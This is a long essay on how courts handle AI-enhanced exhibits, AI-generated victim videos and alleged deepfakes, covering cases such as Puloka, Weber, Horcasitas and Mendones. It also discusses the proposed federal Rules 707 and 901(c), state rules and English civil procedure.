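When a lawyer admits that AI altered or made an exhibit, nobody needs a detector or a signed record to prove it. The exhibit is fairly easy to authenticate, because the lawyer claims only that it came from a particular program. The argument is about whether the program's output is reliable and whether showing it to a jury would be fair.

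### The tests judges apply

American judges use one of two main tests to screen scientific and technical evidence before jurors hear it. The Frye test comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision about an early lie detector. It requires a party relying on a novel method to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Washington and New York still use it.

Federal courts and most states follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The judge decides whether the method is reliable by considering whether anyone has tested it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and what standards govern its use. General acceptance is only one consideration. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, expert testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and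 apply them reliably to the case. Since 2023 the rule's text has required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets all four requirements.

The two tests can give different answers for a new tool. A number-plate reader with a well-measured error rate of 2% might pass under Daubert in the year of its release but fail under Frye until enough examiners had adopted it. Whichever test applies, Rule 403 of the federal rules and similar rules in most states let a judge exclude reliable evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

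### Digital enhancement before generative AI

In *State v. Hayden* (1998), the Washington Court of Appeals considered bloody handprints on a bed sheet from a murder scene. The weave of the fabric hid the ridges. A specialist from the Tacoma police used software to filter out the weave and the background colours, and examiners then matched the prints to Eric Hayden. The specialist testified that the filters only removed material, whereas image restoration fills in missing parts according to an idea of what the picture should look like. Another examiner could repeat the work from the same photograph. The court found no significant dispute among experts about the method and upheld its use under the Frye standard.

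Removing material can do harm, since a filter could erase a real ridge that ran along the weave. But the sheet and the original photograph still existed, so the defence could check. Generative enhancement adds material, which the specialist assured the court his software did not do.

The Connecticut Supreme Court ruled on computer-enhanced and computer-made exhibits in *State v. Swinton* (2004), a murder case in which a bite mark was key evidence. A state police expert had used a program called Lucis to bring out contrast in a photograph of the mark. He explained how the program worked and demonstrated the steps in court. The prosecution's dentist had also presented overlays, made in Adobe Photoshop, that placed the outline of Alfred Swinton's teeth over the mark. The dentist had not made them and could not explain the process. The court approved the contrast enhancement and held that the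 trial judge should not have admitted the overlays, but it let the conviction stand. It considered, among other things, whether the software was reliable, whether a qualified person had operated it and whether that person had followed proper procedures.

Swinton later turned out to be innocent. DNA evidence pointed away from him, the dentist withdrew the bite-mark opinion, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2018, after he spent 18 years in prison. Nobody has blamed the contrast program. The photograph may have shown the mark accurately, but the comparison with his teeth was unsound. Checking how a picture was enhanced does not test an expert's interpretation of it.

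At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, a prosecutor wanted to zoom in on a video on an iPad. The defence objected that Apple's software used AI to invent detail. Judge Bruce Schroeder told the prosecution to prove that it didn't and gave it a short break to find an expert, but the prosecutor ended up showing the clip without zooming. Later in the trial the judge admitted stills that a state laboratory analyst had enlarged with forensic software. The defence had confused AI with interpolation, the ordinary way software enlarges an image, but the judge was right to make the party showing the picture explain what the tool does to it.

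### The Puloka video

Three years later, a court considered a tool that did use a trained model. Joshua Puloka faced three counts of murder after a 2021 shooting at a bar in Washington State. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, a summary for law students, he argued that he had tried to calm the situation, fired in self-defence and hit two bystanders by accident. A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the incident on an iPhone. The jury was going to see the original video, but his lawyers also wanted to show an enhanced version.

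According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker since 1993, had run the video through Topaz's AI software and then processed it in Adobe Premiere Pro. He testified at the hearing that this gave smoother edges and more definition to objects that looked blocky in the original. He acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He did not know which videos Topaz's developers had trained the model on, whether the tool used generative AI or whether forensic video analysts used it.

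Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, testified for the state. He had appeared in court about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for defendants. Fredericks found that objects in the enhanced version had lost their original shape and colour. He compared the software with bicubic and other standard enlargement methods, which give the same result in several approved programs.

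He also pointed out that video compression stores many frames partly as copies of their neighbours, so a hand in one frame may come from a moment earlier. An analyst can tell from the source file which frames are partly copies, but not after Topaz has redrawn them. In a self-defence case about a ten-second encounter, it may matter a great deal whether the camera recorded the hand's position in that frame or compression copied it from an earlier one.

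On 29 March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough of the King County Superior Court excluded the enhanced version. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* explains that he decided the relevant group was forensic video analysts. They had not reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He would probably have found general acceptance among film and video producers, who use such tools all the time. His choice seems right, because a producer only needs the picture to look good, whereas a juror needs to know whether a raised arm was really raised.

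The judge had separate grounds under Washington's versions of Rules 702 and 403. He found that the tool used opaque methods to show what its model predicted, and that jurors would have to sit through a trial within a trial about the software. SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024) also quotes his fear of "a muddling of eyewitness testimony".

Some of these reasons will matter for longer than others. The defence cited no earlier decision approving AI-enhanced video, but the first party to offer any new method has the same problem. The lack of testing was much more serious. Nobody could tell the judge how often the software changed the position of a hand, and the only witness who had used the software could not explain it.

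Excluding the enhanced video hurt the defence less than it might have. According to Casebriefs, Puloka's other expert, Matt Nodel, could still base his testimony on the source video. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole. No one can know whether the enhanced video would have helped him or whether it was accurate.

### Rulings since Puloka

Puloka is a trial-court order, so it does not bind other judges. When Resch surveyed the law in late 2025, no published American decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed the order. This is weak evidence of a settled rule, because many trial rulings on exhibits are oral and unpublished. Newman (2024), in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence*, reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section backed the ruling but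 expected courts to accept similar tools eventually.

Lawyers also have ways to offer an enhanced picture without having the software tested for reliability. They can call it a duplicate, because the federal rules generally admit duplicates on the same terms as originals. Resch advises defence lawyers to answer that a duplicate must accurately reproduce the original, which a video with redrawn frames does not. A party might also call the picture a visual aid. Since December 2024, federal Rule 107 has let judges allow such aids if they help jurors understand the evidence, subject to a balancing test much like Rule 403's. Jurors normally may not take an aid into the jury room, but they will have seen it, and people can remember altered details as real even when the pictures are labelled.

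A New York court applied the Frye test to a different kind of AI output in *Matter of Weber* (October 2024), a dispute over a family trust. A damages expert had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculations. The judge asked Copilot the same question about an investment on three court computers and got three answers, from about $948,000 to just over $951,000. The expert could not recall what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its results. The judge held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should be subject to a Frye hearing. The answers differed by less than half a per cent, which might be tolerable in a rough estimate, but a small change to a number plate in an AI-enhanced image could identify a different car.

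Canadian authorities have mostly relied on existing law. In October 2026, the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) described new guidance for judges in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. The guidance creates no new rules and advises judges to apply the familiar principles of authentication, reliability, weight, chain of custody and cross-examination. Ontario is going further for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has draft rules and expected to have the text ready in November.

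### A sentence vacated over an AI recreation

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in 2021 during a road-rage confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A jury found him guilty, but a judge vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, after friends and relatives had spoken, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written.

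At the start of the video, the figure explained that it was a version of Pelkey recreated with AI from his picture and voice. It then expressed forgiveness for Horcasitas and described the video as "a true representation" of who Pelkey had been. The video also included some real footage of Pelkey.

Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI". He called the forgiveness genuine and said he had not heard Pelkey ask for the maximum sentence. He then imposed the maximum, 10.5 years. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

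On 30 September 2026, three judges of the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in *State v. Horcasitas* but vacated the sentence. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show fundamental error, a demanding standard. The judges ruled that the real footage was permissible but the AI-generated performance was not. They compared the performance with photographs from an earlier Arizona case, *State v. Rose*, that showed a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Gault (2026) reports in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* that the *Rose* photographs had almost crossed the line into prejudice, and that the *Horcasitas* panel thought the AI video did cross it because it "does not reflect actual events".

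The state had a reasonable argument, since relatives may tell a sentencing judge what they believe the victim would have wanted. The state and Pelkey's family argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister and no different from other videos shown at such hearings, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026). The state added that Wales had been close to her brother and that the message was consistent with something he had written, which another brother read out in court.

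The judges answered that the video erased the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what Pelkey thought. If Wales had told the court that her brother would have forgiven his killer, the judge could have weighed her statement as a grieving sister's belief. The video instead used Pelkey's face and voice to present the forgiveness as his own.

Disclosure could not fix this, because telling the judge how the picture and sound were made did not change who appeared to be speaking, and the figure's claim to be a true representation worked against the disclosure. "No disclaimer could cure that error," the panel wrote. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, likewise identifies the problem as attribution, since the video presented the sister's imagined statements as coming directly from the victim. Lang's response is the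 best evidence that the panel was right, because he knew the figure was AI and still treated its forgiveness as something Pelkey had felt.

The video's effect on the length of the sentence is much less clear. The figure in the video forgave Horcasitas, but Judge Lang gave him a year and a half more than the prosecutors wanted. A forgiving victim may have made the killing seem worse, or Lang may have had other reasons. The panel was sure that the video had played a role but conceded that the record did not show exactly how.

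Wales told Gault that the court had never received the video as evidence and that no jury had seen it. This matters less because Lang, rather than a jury, set the sentence. She also thinks a soundbite has misrepresented the judge, who spoke for around half an hour. She expects to read the same script aloud at the new hearing, before the same judge. The ruling probably allows this, because a judge listening to her will know whose words they are.

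The decision concerns sentencing, where judges can hear much that they would keep from a trial jury, so an AI recreation of a victim would presumably face at least as much resistance at trial. The decision doesn't directly address enhanced pictures, but its reasoning applies to some of them. Jurors shown a sharpened frame captioned "AI-enhanced" learn that a program worked on the picture, but they still see a man's hand holding a particular object, with no sign of which parts the camera recorded.

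### The gap that proposed Rule 707 would fill

In Puloka a party offered AI output through an expert, so the usual tests applied. The law is less clear when nobody testifies as an expert. Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who reports a facial recognition result but only pressed the button and does not know how the system works. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. In a more extreme example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

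The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. According to National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), under the first version, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence from a witness. The judiciary published the draft in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

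Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The Rule 702 argument is convincing when an expert relies on AI, but it doesn't address the witness Furman described, who only pushes a button. Commenters disagreed about whether such witnesses are common enough to need a rule. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI results without experts, especially in criminal cases.

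Most commenters agreed that "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that, taken literally, the phrase covers any computer printout. Others wanted the rule to set its own standards. One commenter, quoted in testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), argued that judges should not have to adapt language meant for human expert witnesses to models and algorithms. The committee disliked the idea of separate standards because AI evidence would then face one set of rules when presented with an expert and another when presented without one.

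Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. Hearsay rules generally bar witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. The change would cover the officer quoting ChatGPT, and the existing exceptions would help judges decide what to admit. The committee had considered hearsay and thought it a poor fit, since the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program. Bellin's approach also seems to suit a chatbot's conclusion better than a sharpened photograph, because a picture doesn't obviously make a statement.

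### The May 2026 redraft

On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed a narrower version. It covers "artificial intelligence" as defined in a 2020 federal law, meaning a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. The party offering the evidence must meet the four Rule 702 requirements and give the other side reasonable notice. Ordinarily it must also provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances.

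The draft note that accompanies the rule contains the most practical guidance. It tells judges to ask:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the other side has access to it

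A judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, although an expert may overcome that by describing the system's training and showing that its error rate is low. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. It planned to consult technical experts first, at a meeting on 15 October. PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules* places the meeting in Boston. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes it as a symposium on whether the rule was necessary and how to write it.

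As of early December 2026, neither version is in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee next meets on 5 January 2027 and would have to approve any new round of comment. Under the usual timetable, a rule published in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Until then, federal judges can apply Rules 702 and 403, and lawyers who want to challenge a witness who only ran the software have to argue by analogy.

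### Puloka under the redraft

Rule 707 would not have governed Puloka's trial, which took place in state court and involved an expert. But if he were tried in federal court after the redraft became law, and his lawyers called Racherbaeumer only as the person who ran the software, the case would almost exactly match a situation described in the draft note, in which a technician can operate a program but has no expertise in its validity.

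The rule would probably apply. Topaz predicts pixel values, which fits the definition of AI. The rule also requires that the video be something Rule 702 would cover if a witness presented it. If Racherbaeumer had drawn by hand what he thought the blurred frames showed, most judges would call the drawing an opinion that needed expertise, and the software did the same job. Interpolation is harder to classify because it also estimates values for new pixels. A determined lawyer could call that a prediction, though a judge who knew the forensic standards would be unlikely to agree.

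| Requirement | What the defence had | What might have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Help the jury | A smoother view of a video that the jury would see anyway | Proof that it correctly showed something the original left unclear |
| Sufficient facts or data | Ten seconds of blurred video and a model with unknown training material | The source file and information about the training data |
| Reliable methods | No validation tests | Tests on similar phone video of known events |
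| Reliable application | No forensic review of what the software had changed | A log of versions and settings, and a check against the source frames |
| Expert explanation | A user who called the software opaque | A witness who could explain and defend the tests |
| Notice | A hearing before the jury saw the video | Already met |

The video would therefore fail, for much the same reasons that it failed in Washington. A better-prepared defendant's expert could film 300 staged scuffles on the same model of phone, at the same distance and in similar light, while a good camera recorded what really happened. If the software never changed the position of a hand or a gun, the defence could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%. That might satisfy the redraft and Rule 702 in a federal court, but it might still not be enough in a Washington court, because forensic analysts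 as a group would not yet have accepted the tool.

The redraft's definition could be hard to apply to phone photographs. Some phone cameras now process a picture with a trained model before saving it, so an ordinary photograph taken at full zoom could also count as a product of AI. A judge would probably admit most of these photographs, on the ground that a witness who describes a street is not giving expert testimony. That reasoning would be much weaker if the case depended on a number plate that the phone's software had sharpened.

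## Rules of evidence for suspected fakes

In the Puloka and Horcasitas cases, everyone knew the exhibit involved AI. A court has a harder job when one side offers a recording as genuine and the other side calls it a fake. In American courts, the judge decides whether the jury may see the recording, and the jury decides whether to believe it.

### How little Rule 901 asks

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the judge decides whether the party offering an item has produced enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the item is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to believe the claim herself. If she thinks a video is only 40% likely to be genuine, she should still let the jury see it, provided a reasonable juror could think it more likely genuine than not.

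The usual way to meet the Rule 901 standard is to call a witness who knows the scene or the people in it. Suppose the woman who filmed the van can't testify, and her sister testifies instead. The sister says that she received the video in a family group chat that evening, that it shows their street and the burning shop, and that she recognises the driver as a neighbour. If a cousin swapped the driver's face before forwarding the video, her testimony still satisfies Rule 901 even though the video is fake. Cross-examination may not reveal the swap, because it is good at exposing lies and bad memories, and the sister is honest and remembers correctly what she saw.

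In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the defendant claimed that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognised it. Daniel Capra, a Fordham law professor who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules as its reporter, comments on the case in the committee's May 2026 agenda book. He objects that deepfakes are a problem because they can fool people who know the voice. The recording may well have been genuine, but the witness would also have recognised the voice in a good clone.

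*The Authentication Illusion* (abstract reprinted on Legal Theory Blog) traces the weakness to an unstated assumption in the rules that the people who judge authenticity can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least notice when they can't. The paper's experiment gives good reason to doubt that assumption, because judges and lawyers had no advantage over anyone else.

### A case that ended over deepfakes

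*Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, appears to be one of the first cases in which a court caught a party passing off a suspected deepfake as genuine evidence. The plaintiffs submitted videos of a witness, and Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that in one of them the witness spoke in a monotone, her face was fuzzy, and she twitched and repeated her expressions every few seconds.

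The judge could compare the suspected fake with another exhibit showing the real witness, whose accent, rhythm and gestures were quite different. The mouth movements in the suspect videos didn't fit the words. The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 as the recording device, but the plaintiffs' account required features introduced with the iPhone 15. Pictures supposedly from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

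The court found that two of the videos were deepfakes and ended the plaintiffs' case as a sanction. It remained suspicious of other exhibits but acknowledged that it lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Capra thinks the fakes were among the worst ever made, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would handle better ones. The sanction also works only against dishonest parties. It would be unfair to impose it on the sister, who did not know that the video was false.

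### An indictment in Texas

In Texas, a confidential informant gave the federal government false audiovisual evidence, and a grand jury indicted an innocent person as a result. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without explaining why on the docket. The details came out in open court only in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), a commentator, stresses in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that the informant used AI.

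Neither Rule 901 nor a stricter version of it could have prevented the indictment, because the federal rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries or to applications for search and arrest warrants. A better rule would have helped this defendant only later, by strengthening the defence's position if the case had gone to trial.

### What 931 judges reported

The committee learned of the Texas case from a survey it had requested from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, to find out how often judges were seeing deepfake disputes. In January 2026 the center wrote to all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and to the judges of two specialised courts, and 931 of them (45%) replied.

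Fifteen respondents said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Across 2024 and 2025, ten had seen one such challenge, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four, for a total of 24 to 28. Nine of the 13 district and magistrate judges in this group had seen them only in civil cases.

The researchers could trace only four of the cases that judges mentioned. In the first, the expert report came too late for the court to consider the challenge properly. The second concerned a zoomed-in clip, not a deepfake. The third was the Texas case, and the docket in the fourth showed no dispute about evidence.

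These numbers are small, but the survey counted accusations rather than fakes. Some of the accusations were probably false, and a fake that nobody questioned could not appear in the results. Some disputes also end without a filing or a ruling. The survey left out state courts, and a Virginia judge quoted by Brinsa calls family cases there a hotbed for fabricated images. More than half of the federal judges didn't answer, and they may have seen more or fewer cases than those who did. Erica Yew, a California judge quoted in Capra's memo, believes that fakes are much more common in court than the public record shows, and points out that courts have no central place to report them.

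Five of the fifteen judges with first-hand experience of a challenge wanted a new rule, compared with 55% of those who had never seen a challenge. If experience made no difference, five or fewer of the fifteen would still want one about one time in thirteen, so this is only weak evidence that judges find the existing rules adequate once they have to use them.

Practice varied among the judges surveyed. Of the 17 who described how they had handled a challenge, eight had required the challenger to make some initial showing and nine had not.

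### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The committee has drafted a rule that would settle this. Furman's report of May 2026 gives the wording, which would work as follows:

1. A party that wants to present evidence of AI fabrication gives the other parties reasonable notice before the trial. The judge can excuse late notice, for example if the signs of fakery emerge only once the trial has begun.
2. The challenger presents evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
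3. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury doesn't see it.

The second step applies the low standard of Rule 901 to the challenger. The third step holds the other side to a higher standard, and the judge decides whether they have met it. A judge who thought a video was 40% likely to be genuine would now have to exclude it. If she thought it was 60% likely, she would admit it, and the challenger could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

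Under the draft's explanatory note, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily be enough at the third step, because the witness may sincerely believe a deepfake is real. The sister's testimony would therefore no longer be enough, and the party offering the van video would need something stronger, such as the phone itself, an examiner's report or the recording from the doorbell camera across the road. The draft also covers items that normally need no witness, such as newspapers.

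The hardest question is what counts as enough at the second step. Suppose a man swears that he was never in the street where a video shows him. If his word is enough, any defendant willing to lie under oath can force the other side to prove its video is authentic. But if more is required, an innocent man facing a flawless fake may have nothing else to offer. The draft doesn't specify what is enough, and judges would probably disagree. Of the 679 surveyed judges who had never faced a challenge and described the showing they would require, 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% wanted an expert.

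In September Capra proposed adding to the note a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa counts eight and points out that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. Others include missing metadata, the absence of the original file and gaps in the chain of custody. These are weak grounds for suspicion because they are common in genuine recordings. Platforms strip metadata from almost everything, and bystander video often reaches a court as a copy of a copy, so a challenger could cite all three against a genuine video of a shooting. Judges would have to ask whether these problems are unusual for that kind of recording, and the note would be more useful if it included that instruction.

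The draft is also limited to challenges raised by "a party". In Mendones, the judge herself sensed that something was wrong. The draft doesn't mention a judge's own suspicions, although she could presumably invite the other side to pursue them.

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, have proposed an alternative to the committee's rule. According to NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), it starts in much the same way, but then admits the item only if its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger. A horrifying video that is 60% likely to be genuine would pass the committee's test but might fail theirs. An item that is 40% likely to be genuine would fail the committee's test but might pass theirs if it was important evidence and did little unfair harm. The committee's rule is more predictable. Grimm and Grossman's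 takes account of how much harm a mistake would do, which seems right in principle but leaves more to each judge's discretion.

### Sharpened clips and redrawn faces

The draft covers only generative AI, which it defines as a computer system that emulates "the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. The committee chose this term on the advice of Rebecca Delfino, a law professor. She feared that a rule about AI in general would expose legitimate evidence, such as a security-camera video sharpened with AI-based filters, to attack. Capra agreed that a rule that covers too little is better than one that makes ordinary exhibits more expensive to prove.

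But many AI sharpening tools fit the definition. A learned upscaler creates new pixels based on patterns in its training pictures. Suppose the owner of the doorbell camera runs the clip of the van through an upscaler before giving it to the police, who take it for the original. The defence could quote the definition, while the prosecution could quote Delfino. A judge would probably follow the definition, because Delfino's example appears in neither the draft nor its note.

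The prosecution could still argue that nobody "fabricated" anything. That word matters more now than it did in November 2024, when the version the committee considered covered "potentially fabricated or altered" evidence, according to the UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. A sharpened clip is obviously altered, but whether it is partly fabricated depends on what the sharpening did, which can't be determined from the tool's name.

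A redrawn face seems an easier case, at least when a chatbot drew it. Suppose a stranger asks an image-generating chatbot to clear up the driver's blurred face, and the picture reaches the prosecution as an ordinary still from the video. The chatbot is generative on any reading, and it made up the face. The defence can meet its burden by producing the blurred frame, and the prosecution can't show that the face is authentic, so the judge excludes the picture. An app sold as a photo sharpener could invent a face too, but the prosecution could then argue that this was the kind of enhancement the drafters meant to protect.

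| Exhibit offered as the camera's own recording | Generative AI under the draft? | Fabricated in part? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip with more contrast | No | No | Ordinary Rule 901 |
| Clip from a learned upscaler | Yes by the definition, no by Delfino's example | Arguable | Uncertain |
| Face redrawn by a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Excluded, if the defence can find the original frame |
| Full-zoom photograph sharpened inside the phone | Probably | Arguable | Uncertain, and there may be no earlier copy |

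The draft wouldn't help the defence against a picture that the prosecutor openly presents as AI-sharpened. The defence would have to challenge the picture's reliability instead, under Rule 702 or perhaps one day under the proposed Rule 707.

In May the committee asked for advice on whether to cover all AI. That would catch the sharpening app, but also harmless tools such as speech-to-text transcription, which Delfino wanted to leave alone. It would be better to ask, as Jia and colleagues do, whether AI changed the detail in dispute. Capra's memo quotes a similar view from a Forbes article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel, who would accept a face that software has guessed at as a lead but never as evidence of identity. With such a test, though, the parties would have to argue about what was in dispute before arguing about the picture.

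### Whether courts need a new rule

Some experts would leave Rule 901 alone. Ed Cheng, a law professor whose essay the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also reprints in part, expects that as fakes become common, jurors will learn to trust recordings less and rely more on the person who presents them. He notes that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts generally handle this with cross-examination and experts instead of special rules. Capra replies that many jurors would be fooled in the years before they learned to be skeptical. Learning to trust all videos a little less also wouldn't help a juror tell a genuine one from a fake.

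Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, and she still thought so in 2026, according to Starling Lab (2026). The small number of known cases supports her view. Capra had earlier found no reported cases to which the rule would apply, but by April 2026 he could describe several. The strongest reason for the draft is his argument that, under the existing rules, an item can still go to the jury on a low standard even when a challenger produces solid evidence that it is fake.

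### The Boston meeting, and where the draft stands

According to Brinsa, the committee opened its meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting them will exist. She added that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. Devin Norder, a product director at Meta, said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media, and that this output now takes little time or money to make. The panel also included Hany Farid and specialists from Northwestern University and NIST.

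The press concentrated on the industry's warning, as in IBTimes UK's headline *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Anderson's remark was a forecast about images on their own, but an examiner may also have the phone. Both witnesses have worked on the C2PA standard, which gave them a professional reason to think that records of origin will matter more than detection. Brinsa considers their assessment honest but worries about who will own those records.

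If Anderson is right, the draft rule would protect people best against crude fakes, because a better fake has fewer flaws for a challenger to point to at the second step. Someone shown in a flawless fake would need evidence from outside the recording, such as proof that they were elsewhere. Several judges in the survey said they would accept such evidence.

No version of Rule 901(c) is in force. In May the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now, but that it would perfect the text and hold it in reserve until courts needed it. In September the committee's supervising body still listed the deepfake rule as a possibility under discussion in its *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026). Law360 reports a retreat from AI rules, so the committee is unlikely to adopt the draft soon.

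A rule held in reserve could also arrive late. Capra calculated that even if the committee had approved the draft for public comment in May 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. Publishing a draft early would have carried little risk, since the committee could have withdrawn it after the comments, as he pointed out. Waiting avoids a rule built around technology that may change, but it delays any rule by at least a year.

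### State rules and an English comparison

State courts handle most American trials and don't have to wait for the federal committee. Some have kept the traditional approach. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes and held that a party offering a video need not rule out every possibility that it is false. In 2019, a Colorado appeals court refused to impose strict requirements on every recording when nobody had plausibly claimed alteration. New York's highest court was more demanding in *Matter of M.S.* (2026). The Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) had drafts of Rules 707 and 901 by January 2025.

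Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court. A lawyer whose client brings in ten photographs would have to ask who took them and with what. This check happens before any dispute begins and requires nothing from the court. It could stop a careless lawyer from passing on a client's forgery, which is probably a greater danger than deliberate fraud by lawyers. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence.

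The Louisiana duty doesn't help when people represent themselves. Scott Schlegel, an appeals judge in that state, gives the example of a wife who clones her husband's voice in a threatening message and takes it to a courthouse. He is sure a judge would sign the protective order. Such hearings move quickly, and the husband may not hear the recording until the order is in place. The two-step federal draft would not help him much either, since it is written for parties who have time to exchange notices and evidence.

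In civil cases, a challenger has to show less in England and Wales than it would under the federal draft. Under Rule 32.19 of the Civil Procedure Rules, a party that receives a document from the other side is treated as admitting its authenticity unless it serves notice requiring proof at trial. "Document" includes video and audio recordings. The challenger needs no evidence of fakery to serve the notice, which is due by the deadline for witness statements or within seven days of receiving the document, whichever is later.

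A person shown in a flawless fake can therefore demand proof without first finding a mistake in it, but so can someone lying about a genuine recording. English civil courts can tolerate such false challenges more easily than American criminal courts can. In English civil cases, a judge usually decides without a jury, so there are no jurors to shield from a doubtful exhibit. The losing side also normally pays much of the winner's legal costs, which makes a groundless challenge expensive.

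## Genuine images dismissed as fake

In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. They expected this advantage to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so that warning people about fakes would also help liars.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that a viewer still gives to a genuine recording being fake after it has passed a detector. Suppose she believes that 20% of similar recordings are fake, and the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. Out of 100 recordings, 4 fakes and 72 genuine ones pass, so she should give this one about a 5% chance of being fake. If she instead believes that half of similar recordings are fake, 10 fakes and 45 genuine ones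 pass, and the chance rises to 18%, even though the recording and the detector are the same.

In this model, signatures would remove the liar's dividend for signed recordings but raise it for unsigned ones. The model assumes that nobody can forge a signature, which is optimistic after the Nikon and Pixel cases.

### Lies, honest doubt and general distrust

Suppose the driver of the van sees the woman's genuine video online and claims that AI made it. He knows he was there, so he is lying. His neighbour, who has seen only a dark, compressed copy, may sincerely doubt it. A third person may have stopped believing any online video, and would dismiss even a clear copy of this one.

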